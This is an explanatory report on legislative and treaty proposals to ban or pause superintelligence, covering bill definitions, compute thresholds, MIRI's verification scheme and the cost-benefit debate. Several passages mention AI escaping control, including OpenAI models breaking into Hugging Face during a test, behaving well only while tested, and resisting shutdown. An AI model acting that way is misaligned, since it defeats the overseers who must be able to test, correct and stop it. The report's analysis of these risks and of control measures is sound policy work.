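Each definition misclassifies some systems. The first system in this table resembles ESM3, a protein-design model that EvolutionaryScale trained with slightly more than 10^24 operations and released in 2024. The other three are invented.

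| System | Exceeds humans in most domains? | Could disempower humanity? | Took at least 10^25 operations to train? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs proteins better than any biochemist and does nothing else | No | Probably not | No |
| Equals good human researchers at everything but surpasses nobody | No | Perhaps, in many copies | Yes |
| Hacks and manipulates brilliantly, and is mediocre at other work | No | Possibly | Yes |
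| Surpasses everyone at everything, thanks to an unusually efficient training method | Yes | Yes | No |

Most people would want the protein designer to stay legal, because it could help find medicines. A capability definition would allow it, since one superhuman skill falls far short of most cognitive tasks. It is less clear whether the danger definition would ban it. Someone might use the system to design a toxin, but it can't plan or carry out a takeover by itself. A compute limit of 10^25 operations would allow it, but the 10^24 limit that MIRI proposes would forbid a system like ESM3 unless the drafters added an exemption.

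An AI that only matches human researchers is a more serious problem for definitions based on capability. A ban on AI that *exceeds* human performance wouldn't apply to it, but its owner could run 100,000 copies day and night, and those copies could do the research that leads to superintelligence.

Defining superintelligence by the danger it poses matches what advocates fear, but nobody can safely test whether a system meets that definition. A regulator can't let a system try to overthrow a government, and a system that behaves well only during tests would pass any milder test. The amount of compute used to train a system indicates little about what it can do, but a company knows before training begins whether it will exceed a compute limit.

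### Definitions in two congressional bills

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to test advanced AI. Its text appears in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws. Under this bill, AI is superintelligent only if it has all of these traits, or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

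1. It works autonomously for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives.
2. It matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
3. It might be able to change its own functions in ways that could plausibly escape human control.

A system needs all three, so the brilliant hacker in the table doesn't count. A superhuman adviser that only answers questions would probably count under the "easily modified" clause, because developers routinely turn chatbots into agents by connecting them to software that lets them act.

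The bill orders research on superintelligence rather than banning it, so this vague definition does much less harm than it would in a law that sends people to prison. The bill would forbid companies to deploy an advanced system unless they took part in a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The Energy Department would also have to tell Congress whether superintelligence seemed likely and propose ways to prevent or manage it, possibly including nationalisation.

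The bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar does the second, and its sponsors have described its target in several ways. In his office's announcement of the bill on 3 September 2026, Sanders said he wanted to ban systems that "humanity cannot fully control". Taken literally, that would include the agents that OpenAI lost control of during testing. The sponsors' one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, is more specific and defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks.

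When the sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September, their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, instead described AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". The earlier wording might have banned today's frontier models as superintelligence, because they already match people across a broad range of tasks, including coding, translation and mathematics. The later wording probably wouldn't, but it doesn't specify which humans a system has to beat. An AI that outdid the average adult in most fields could still be far behind the best expert in each.

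Under both descriptions, AI also counts as superintelligence if it could disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The earlier summary also mentioned "undermining" the government, which is a lower bar. Because this danger test is enough on its own, the bill would cover the hacker that Hawley and Blumenthal's definition misses.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

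Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House a day later as H.R. 10538, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Both versions are in committee, and few people expect this Congress to pass them. The bill would ban superintelligence and traits that might lead to it. It would also pause development of the most advanced AI, then introduce licensing.

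The ban on superintelligence is permanent. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that nobody could develop, deploy, acquire or distribute such a system. This goes further than the conditional prohibition in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, because scientific agreement and public support would not lift the ban unless Congress changed the law.

The second ban is meant to stop development before anyone reaches superintelligence. It covers any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six of these, and having any one makes a system illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy, even inside the company that made it. They include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the ability to get around restrictions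 and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and self-modification. The ban would cover the human-level researcher in the table, since an AI that does AI research has a forbidden trait whether or not it surpasses humans.

The pause would define advanced systems by the amount of computation used to train them, which in the House version is generally at least 10^25 operations. During the pause, companies couldn't train, modify or fine-tune such a system (train a finished model a little more), or deploy one they had not yet released. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had established its safety rules.

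Those conditions give a lot of power to whoever runs the government. A president who opposed AI could prolong the pause indefinitely by leaving posts in the department empty, while one who wanted faster AI could fill them within months and write weak rules.

After the pause, the department would run a licensing system similar to the FDA's. A company would submit its plans for approval before developing an advanced model and would need approval again before deploying it. The department could inspect models and order a company to disconnect a dangerous one from the internet, change it or disable it. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that inspectors found, but this would work only if people still controlled the system, and advocates worry most about a system that can prevent its own shutdown.

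The penalties are severe:

- **Prison:** up to 20 years for company decision-makers, and for people unconnected with a company, who recklessly break certain provisions. Sanders and Casar compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.
- **A ban from the industry:** ten years for some other people involved.
- **Forfeiture:** a company could lose the assets and intellectual property connected with the violation, along with its permission to operate.
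- **The "corporate death penalty":** MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains this as forcing a company to dissolve, cancel its charter and stop doing business for good.

The threat of prison and dissolution could deter even a company that couldn't pay damages. The law could punish its executives for building a superintelligent system, before that system causes harm and while courts still exist to enforce the law.

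Congress can't forbid other countries to build superintelligence. The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against it, coordinate with allies and restrict exports. The new department would work on this with the State Department. In the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Sanders compared the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. But the domestic ban would apply even without a treaty, which worries people who think a rival would overtake the United States.

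### What a 10^25 threshold covers

The most advanced AI models already exceed a threshold of 10^25 training operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it finished in 2022, and by mid-2025 Epoch had counted more than 30 models above the threshold. The EU's AI Act uses the same number, but only to identify general-purpose models that it presumes pose a "systemic risk" and therefore need extra safety work.

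Some of those models are free to download. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it released in 2024, and thousands of people have copies. If the House bill's pause applies to everyone, a hospital that fine-tuned its copy to summarise patients' notes would break the law. A company might also be unable to retrain a released model to remove a safety flaw until the department existed and could supervise the work. Legislators could solve both problems by exempting small changes and safety fixes, but they would have to decide how much fine-tuning counts as small.

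A lower threshold would affect many more developers. Hawley and Blumenthal set their threshold at 10^26 operations. Scher and colleagues, who drafted MIRI's agreement, would forbid training above 10^24, a limit that several models near the frontier in 2025 exceeded. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 operations to train R1, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, and they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

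Whatever number legislators choose, it will become more permissive over time. Researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. If that continues, after *t* years a run of *C* operations achieves as much as a run of

C × 3^t

operations did at the start. To keep the most capable legal model at the same level, legislators would have to lower the limit to C / 3^t. For a limit that starts at 10^25, this gives:

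| Years after the law passes | What a run of 10^25 operations is worth, in operations at the original efficiency | Limit needed to hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^27 | 4.1 × 10^22 |

After three years, a company could stay within the limit and still train a model as capable as one that would have needed 27 times as much computing power when the law passed. DeepSeek's R1 was already much better at mathematics and coding than the original GPT-4, although DeepSeek used only about a fifth as many operations to train it.

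A fixed ceiling would still slow progress considerably. Companies have recently increased the compute of their largest training runs by a factor of four or more each year. Combined with the gains in efficiency, that makes a factor of 12 a year, or about 1,700 over three years, compared with 27 from efficiency alone under a ceiling. The ceiling might also slow the efficiency gains, because researchers often need large experiments to learn which new methods work. So a fixed ceiling could delay superintelligence by years, but probably can't prevent it for decades.

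Both bills would allow changes to which AI systems they cover. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the secretary of the new department would adjust the threshold annually. This can keep up with yearly improvements, but it lets one official weaken the law by raising the threshold. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, a new definition of an advanced system would need a joint resolution of Congress before it takes effect. That makes the law harder to weaken, but the process is probably too slow to keep up.

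Lowering the limit also has a drawback, since each reduction affects more people. After one year on the schedule in the table, the limit would cover training runs the size of R1's. After three years, it would cover the training run for ESM3, a protein-design tool, which would then need a government license because chatbots had come to need less computing power to train.

### MIRI's draft international agreement

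In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft agreement that shows how the prohibition in that year's statement could work in practice. To address falling training costs, it would restrict research as well as computing power. The United States and China would lead the agreement and be the first members of an executive council that could change its terms. Other states would join over time.

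The agreement divides training into three bands:

- **Up to 10^22 operations:** anyone may train without permission.
- **From 10^22 to 10^24:** the developer needs approval, and inspectors monitor the run.
- **Above 10^24:** nobody may train.

To enforce these limits, governments would need to know where the world's AI chips are. Under the agreement, anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in a facility where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI data centres, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could still use existing models in the monitored facilities, because the agreement restricts training new ones.

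Sixteen chips running at half their rated 8-bit speed could do 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in about two years. Someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could therefore enter the band that requires approval within days. The chip limit is still a reasonable safeguard at today's efficiency, because two years is a long time to hide a project and the result would be smaller than many existing models. After three more years of progress, though, the same two-year run would be equivalent to 2.7 × 10^25 operations today, more than OpenAI used for GPT-4, and with much better methods than OpenAI had in 2022.

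This is the drafters' main reason for restricting research. If efficiency kept improving, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips and eventually people's home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were. They also give two other reasons:

1. **Progress sometimes jumps.** They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of normal progress. Another jump like that could make the limits far too loose before anyone noticed.
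2. **Someone might find a different approach to AI altogether.** If it needed far fewer chips, monitoring data centres would miss it.

The restrictions would cover research that makes general-purpose AI more capable and research that would help people defeat the agreement's inspections. Narrow, safe uses such as self-driving cars would be exempt, and a protein-design model like ESM3 presumably could be too. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but point out that governments already restrict the publication of nuclear research.

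The nuclear precedent also shows how hard this can be. In 1979 the US government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. Most people still couldn't build a hydrogen bomb, because they couldn't get the materials. But a leaked method for training AI more cheaply would be immediately useful to anyone with enough chips, so the restriction on research is more important and a single leak would do more damage.

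If a country openly refuses to comply with the agreement, members would first impose export controls on chips and the machines that make them, then sanctions. If these fail, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the country's AI project, wording broad enough to include sabotage or military action. Scher and colleagues think the agreement has to reach every country because smaller groups wouldn't buy enough time. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both the United States and China, without global enforcement, might last a couple of years before another country caught up.

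The drafters accept that governments won't agree to all this at once. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, then adding stricter limits as political support grows, much as past arms control developed. The risk is that efficient algorithms and chips would keep spreading during the early stages, so the later limits would have to be stricter than those now proposed.

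The halt would end only when AI was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as several years of success at solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project to build advanced AI. These are much more detailed than the statement's "broad scientific consensus", though still open to argument. The statement also requires strong public support, which isn't among their suggested conditions.

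### ControlAI's "A Narrow Path"

ControlAI's plan *A Narrow Path*, published in 2024, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Like the Sanders–Casar bill, it would prohibit some abilities as well as superintelligence. It would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems, and systems that can escape the environments their developers keep them in. Developers of other powerful models would need a licence, and a treaty would extend the rules to other countries.

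The second of these prohibitions would have been easy to apply to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI could not have avoided it by arguing that its models didn't surpass humans in most domains, because the rule would have depended only on whether they could escape. It is much clearer than a ban on superintelligence, but to prevent an escape, a regulator would still have to discover the ability beforehand.

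ControlAI is also working with legislators in several countries on bans like one proposed in Britain, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A supporter of the British proposal called superintelligence "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

### Whether people could tell what was illegal

In *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, Del Schlangen argues that the Sanders–Casar bill would ban AI that companies already use. The first trait the bill forbids is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and Schlangen points to the sponsors' press release, which says that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. If that is right, the frontier laboratories' current models would become illegal as soon as the bill passed. Schlangen also notes that "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in the bill, without a definition, even though Casar has made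 stopping it a priority.

The sponsors seem to intend much of this. In the press release, Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. After METR's report on Anthropic, he called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone. The bill does target present-day AI, but its supporters would see this as a reason to pass it.

They have a harder time reconciling it with their assurances that ordinary AI would survive. Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI, and Tom's Guide notes that it wouldn't automatically prohibit every chatbot. But a company generally uses the same model to answer customers' questions and to write code for its researchers. If that model has a forbidden trait, the company may not deploy it for either purpose.

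The listed traits could also apply to systems that nobody considers dangerous:

- Researchers have long used programs that automatically search for better neural-network designs, which automates part of AI research.
- Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players in 2019, bluffed. A ban on AI that can deceive humans might cover it.
- A spam filter that updates itself as new messages arrive is, in a sense, modifying its own functions.

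A court would probably read the bill more sensibly than this, since the traits are meant to be ones that "could lead to" superintelligence. But that phrase is very vague, and a person facing 20 years in prison shouldn't have to guess how a court will read it. Legislators could reduce the problem by banning conduct instead of capacity. A company can't easily remove a model's ability to do AI research without making it worse at ordinary programming, but it can obey a rule against running thousands of agents that design and train new models with nobody checking their work. To enforce such a rule, regulators would need to see how companies use their models internally.

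Schlangen's second objection is that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. American law generally treats people as reckless if they consciously ignore a substantial and unjustified risk. The drafters have good reason to cover recklessness, because developers don't choose a model's abilities one by one and often discover them after training. A law that required intent might never apply to anyone. The word "knowingly" in California's computer crime law already creates this difficulty in the case against OpenAI.

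But recklessness is hard to judge when experts disagree about the risk. Someone who thinks any frontier training run might produce superintelligence could call them all reckless, while someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away could call none of them that. The licensing system could help, because prosecutors would struggle to call a company reckless if it had submitted its plans, received approval and done what it promised. A company that hid its plans, or went well beyond them, would have much less of an excuse.

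### Evasion and verification

Clear rules can still be easy to break in secret. But Scher and colleagues think inspectors could enforce limits on training because frontier AI takes thousands of specialised, expensive chips, which only a few companies can make. This resembles nuclear arms control, where inspectors can track uranium and enrichment equipment more easily than knowledge of how to build a bomb.

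New chips are easier to monitor than the very large number of older ones that already exist, because governments can track new chips from the factory. Scher and colleagues argue that finding the older chips would still matter even if new ones soon greatly outnumber them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. If 100,000 unmonitored chips are enough to train a forbidden model, inspecting another 10 million wouldn't prevent that training.

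Governments would locate chips by combining sales records, intelligence, electricity use, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. They wouldn't rely on owners to report their chips, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding some. Once the chips were found, inspectors would need physical access to them, since remote checks are at an early stage and owners could probably defeat them. Better monitoring hardware built into the chips might eventually make frequent visits unnecessary.

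A country could also cheat within the compute limits by using a forbidden training method. The drafters would have inspectors check that every approved run of 10^22 to 10^24 operations uses methods from an agreed list. An unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had been doing illegal research. The check wouldn't cover runs below 10^22 operations, but those are too small to matter much unless efficiency improves enormously.

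Research is harder to monitor than chips, because an idea doesn't need a building or a power supply. Scher and colleagues argue that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and watch for signs of secret projects. These measures might expose a large project, which needs many people to keep quiet, but they seem much less likely to catch five researchers with a good idea, especially if their government wants them to succeed. The drafters say it is hard to predict how well their measures would prevent covert projects.

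This monitoring would give governments new powers over scientists and computers, which they could abuse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest safeguards such as narrow legal powers and joint control by several countries. They also argue that the alternative is worse, because without an agreement, one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That comparison would persuade only someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon. If it is 50 years away, the surveillance would begin decades before the danger it was meant to prevent.

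Compute limits have another weakness that is growing quickly. Developers can now improve a model's answers by letting it work on a problem for longer, which takes more computing power when people use the model but not when the company trains it. The agreement lets people keep running existing models, so these improvements could continue. The drafters allowed this to preserve the benefits of current AI, and thought this approach would probably be enough if governments acted soon.

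They also write that the 2025 draft would stop being enough once a company has trained an AI that can do a substantial part of AI research. Governments would then have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it, they argue, because the AI could find more efficient algorithms that make up for the limits on chips. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, which suggests that this point may be close or already past. If so, an agreement signed now would need stricter controls than the draft contains, such as limits on using existing models for AI research. The Sanders–Casar bill would impose such a limit, but only in the United States, by forbidding companies to deploy research-automating AI even internally. Enforcing the limit worldwide would require inspectors to tell whether a data centre full of AI agents was designing the next model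 or writing ordinary software, which would be hard because both involve running the same model to produce code.

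## Whether slowing or banning would do more harm than good

The Sanders–Casar bill would bind American companies even if no other country passed a similar law. Many of its critics accept that superintelligence could be dangerous but expect that trying to stop it would leave people worse off. They fear that a rival country would take the lead, patients would die waiting for cures, governments would abuse their new powers, or the law would make AI more dangerous.

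### Handing the lead to China

The objection about China has three premises:

1. If the United States stops alone, Chinese developers will catch up and carry on.
2. They will then build superintelligence.
3. A superintelligence built in China would be worse than one built in America.

Advocates of a ban mostly accept that it would end the American lead in AI. Scher and colleagues, who think a pause by the United States alone would last only about six months, list the loss of that lead among the drawbacks of the treaty they propose.

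The third premise depends on whether anyone can control a superintelligence. If nobody can, a Chinese one would be as deadly to Americans as an American one, and building it first would bring no benefit. If its makers can control it, their government might dominate every other country, so losing the race would matter a great deal. The case for racing is therefore stronger the more likely control is to succeed, and many people who disagree about China disagree because they estimate that likelihood differently.

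But even people who are sure that control would fail gain little from a national ban that no other country copies, because it would delay the disaster they expect by perhaps six months. The objection is therefore very strong against a permanent American ban as the whole policy. It is weaker against a temporary American halt meant to start negotiations, and it doesn't apply to an agreement that China joins and inspectors can verify.

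So far the United States and China have agreed to talk. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. Presidents Trump and Xi also agreed on a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would share.

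On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump's next meeting with Xi, in Shenzhen, would advance the AI dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

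None of these commitments limits what either country may build. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. The consultant Paul Triolo raises a practical obstacle in the same article. Before either government can warn the other about an incident, it needs a domestic system that requires companies to report incidents to it. California's law, for example, did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach.

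The US-China talks are some evidence against the idea that China would never cooperate. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, China's foreign ministry called the talks an "important pathway" for global AI governance and wants the United Nations to have a central role. Bessent has suggested discussing AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, and neither government benefits from those. The talks could also be the first stage of the gradual approach that Scher and colleagues favour, although a shared hotline would fall far short of a ban.

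### Deterrence by sabotage

The second premise, that China would go on to build superintelligence, assumes that nobody would stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A country that believes a rival is close to dominating the world with AI has a strong reason to sabotage the rival's project, for instance by hacking its training run or attacking its data centres. If each side expects sabotage, neither gains much by racing ahead.

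Deterrence of this kind would make a pause less risky, because a country that had stopped training could still threaten one that continued. It would also make racing less attractive, since the leading country might lose its data centres just before it won.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that the balance would be stable. Laboratories' security would have to be strong enough to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing the models, yet weak enough for foreign governments to watch the work and disrupt it. This may be possible while frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to hide, but not if a smaller, hidden project could do the same work. A government could also mistake an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance and attack it, and the other side might retaliate.

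Barnett and Scher, who both work at MIRI, compare this situation with three others. They rate each for four dangers:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build the means to halt AI, then halt it together | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| The US government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies continue with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
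| Countries deter each other with threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The halt gets the best ratings, which is unsurprising because MIRI, the institute that made them, campaigns for one. The ratings are judgements, and they assume each scenario has come about. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that a halt is difficult to implement. If governments tried and failed to agree on one, they might end up in another of the scenarios, with less trust than before. The halt's "low" rating for risk of war is also debatable, because MIRI's draft treaty would permit members to disrupt the AI projects of countries that refused to comply.

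The table is more persuasive as a criticism of racing. Besides beating China to superintelligence, an American project would have to prevent theft of its models, avoid a war, align the AI and turn its technical lead into lasting control, all without letting its own leaders seize power.

### How many lives a delay would cost

About 170,000 people die every day. If an aligned superintelligence could cure most diseases and reverse ageing, a law that delayed it would let many of those people die. Bostrom, who did much to make the dangers of superintelligence widely known, has also made the most detailed case for this objection. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a heart patient considering risky surgery, who might die from the operation but will die from the disease without it.

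His simplest model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. After a successful launch, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, then launching gives people more expected years when

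(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Most advocates want to wait until superintelligence is safe, so Bostrom also asks how long a wait is worthwhile. In this version a person's chance of dying each year is *m₀* = 1/40 before the launch and *m₁* = 1/1,400 afterwards, and safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. Under these assumptions, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

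(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k),

where *k* is the rate of safety progress (about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year). If the risk is already lower than this, the best time is immediately.

Suppose the risk is 20% today and falls by 10% a year. The formula gives a target of 18.6%, which researchers would reach in 8.1 months, the same wait that appears in the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Applying the model to other waits shows how much each would cost:

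| Launch after | Risk that the launch kills everyone | Chance of dying before the launch | Expected years of life left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 20% | 0% | 1,120 |
| 8.1 months | 18.6% | 1.7% | 1,121 |
| 5 years | 11.8% | 11.8% | 1,094 |
| 20 years | 2.4% | 39% | 844 |

In this model, waiting five years instead of eight months lowers life expectancy by only about 2% and reduces the chance of extinction from 18.6% to 11.8%. Anyone who thinks extinction is even slightly worse than the same number of separate deaths would probably prefer to wait five years. Waiting 20 years is much harder to justify, because 39% of people would die during the wait.

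### Which assumptions drive the result

The eight-month answer depends heavily on the death rate. The model's constant rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average life expectancy, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year, because most people alive today are at little risk of dying soon. Using 0.75% instead lengthens the best wait from 8 months to about 11 years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the death rate of people alive now will rise as they age, but the model clearly overstates how many of them would die during a short delay.

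The 1,400-year lifespan matters about as much. If superintelligence would extend the average person's remaining life from 40 years to 60, the best wait in the same example is almost 11 years, even at the higher death rate. If people value each year of life 3% less than the year before, the best wait is 2.6 years.

Faster safety research can favour a longer wait. At 50% progress a year, the best wait is 2.6 years, because each year makes the launch much safer. At 1% a year, waiting achieves so little that it is best to launch immediately, despite the 20% risk. An advocate who thinks alignment will take many decades can't easily use this model to support a ban unless the risk is very high. At 80% risk and 1% progress, the best wait is 14.3 years.

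Bostrom also counts only people who are already alive. He notes that very long delays can be best if future generations count and the delays reduce existential risk, but he leaves that analysis for later work. Advocates who base their case on trillions of future lives can therefore reject his starting point, while those who follow Shulman and Thornley in counting only living people have to answer his argument.

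Prioritarians, who give extra weight to people who are worse off, also have a reason to favour building superintelligence sooner. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people have less to lose from a risky launch and more to gain from an early one. However, a young person who is content with life could reasonably object to taking that risk for someone else's benefit.

Bostrom expects researchers to learn the most about safety once they have the actual system to study, so he favors building it quickly and pausing before releasing it widely. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months after developers have the system, then at 25% a year for another year, and slowly after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years.

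This plan works only if developers can study a very dangerous system without losing control of it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any public launch. If a superintelligence could escape the same way, the most dangerous moment might be when developers first run it, and a pause before release would come too late.

Delaying advanced AI could lose income as well as lives. Suppose advanced AI would raise annual world economic growth by one percentage point. A one-year delay would then leave later output about 1% lower, a loss of roughly $1 trillion a year, or $10 trillion over ten years. If the delay lowered the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it would save 8.3 million lives in expectation, which would justify the loss if a life is valued at more than about $1.2 million. American agencies use values several times as high. But if the delay didn't reduce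 the risk, the $10 trillion would be lost without saving any lives from extinction.

### Whether narrow AI could replace the benefits

Advocates of a ban reply that much of AI's benefit doesn't require superintelligence. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold helps researchers develop medicines by predicting the shapes of proteins, and it can't plan a takeover. MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep using current AI and would exempt narrow, safe applications, although Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would mean giving up some useful capabilities.

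Bostrom agrees that specialised AI, or medical research without AI, might produce effective treatments for ageing. Waiting would then do much less harm. In the formula above, if the death rate before launch fell as low as the rate afterwards, the acceptable risk would be zero. His fuller model is less strict, because it assumes that life after a successful launch would be better as well as longer. Even so, with a starting risk of 50%, such treatments lengthen the best pause in one scenario from 1.3 years to 6.3. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

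He doubts that AI just short of general intelligence would lower death rates quickly, since new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach billions of people. But treatments designed by a superintelligence would face the same delays, at least at first. Narrow AI can plausibly provide better drugs and earlier diagnoses. Nobody knows whether either narrow AI or superintelligence could reverse ageing. A ban would be easier to defend if governments also spent heavily on narrow medical AI and the law didn't accidentally forbid protein-design models.

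### Power for governments and licensed companies

Even a ban that prevented superintelligence might do lasting political damage. Governments can't enforce one without watching chips, laboratories and researchers, and officials could use the same powers against dissidents or business rivals. Bostrom warns that a strong system for enforcing a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism. A global ban might also last forever, because no country would remain outside the system to show that the ban had become unnecessary.

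Scher and colleagues at MIRI concede that the agreement they propose would create some routes to authoritarian rule, and that inspections might leak sensitive information. They still think the current path is more dangerous. But Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a lasting bad regime as "medium" under both a halt and light regulation. On MIRI's ratings, the advantage of a halt over light regulation is that it lowers the risks of losing control of AI, misuse and war.

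The power officials need to enforce a ban depends on what they have to monitor. Inspecting a few hundred large data centres would give them little control over ordinary people. Restricting research would give them much more, and so would inspecting home computers, which might become necessary if training becomes cheap enough. The objection that enforcement gives officials too much power therefore grows stronger the longer a ban lasts, unless the restrictions on research succeed.

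Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "off switch" before deciding whether to use it. The switch would consist of the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand. This stage matters to anyone worried about government power, because the monitoring it involves would begin years before any halt and continue even if one never came.

A law that stops companies but exempts armies could make the problem worse, because research may move into secret military projects with less public oversight and more interest in weapons. Bostrom adds that this could make a coup easier. A treaty that covered military projects would avoid this, but governments would find it harder to accept.

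Licensing could also concentrate power in a few companies. Suppose a licence costs $20 million in legal fees, audits and paperwork. A company that spends $1 billion on a training run would hardly notice, but a laboratory with a total budget of $10 million couldn't apply. This matters less if only billion-dollar projects need a licence, since small laboratories can't afford those anyway. It matters more if the compute threshold falls each year to cover smaller projects.

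A ban could permanently protect today's leading companies from new competitors at the top of the market, even though it might seem fairer than licensing because it forbids the same thing to everyone. This would happen if companies could keep selling the models they had already trained but nobody could train a new one as large. Legislators could respond by regulating prices or requiring the leaders to give others access to their models. Both would be large interventions in the industry, and advocates of a ban rarely discuss them.

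### A sudden jump when the pause ends

A pause on training might not stop companies from buying chips or finding better methods. When the pause ended, they could use all those chips and methods in a single very large training run. AI researchers call this an *overhang*. The resulting model might be no more capable than AI would have been without the pause, but it would arrive suddenly, and people would have had no chance to learn from the failures of the models in between.

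The size of the jump depends on what the pause covers. If computing power kept growing fourfold each year and efficiency threefold, as they have recently, the first run after a three-year pause would be far larger than the last one before it:

| What continues during the pause | Increase in effective computing power when it ends |
|---|---|
| Growth in chips and better methods | 64 × 27, or about 1,700 times |
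| Growth in chips only | 64 times |
| Better methods only | 27 times |
| Neither | None |

The top row is probably too high for a real pause. Companies buy chips partly to train better models, so they would buy fewer if a pause stopped that training, though they would still need some to run the models they already have. A pause of a few months would cause a much smaller jump, and a pause that limited both chips and research, as MIRI proposes, might cause hardly any.

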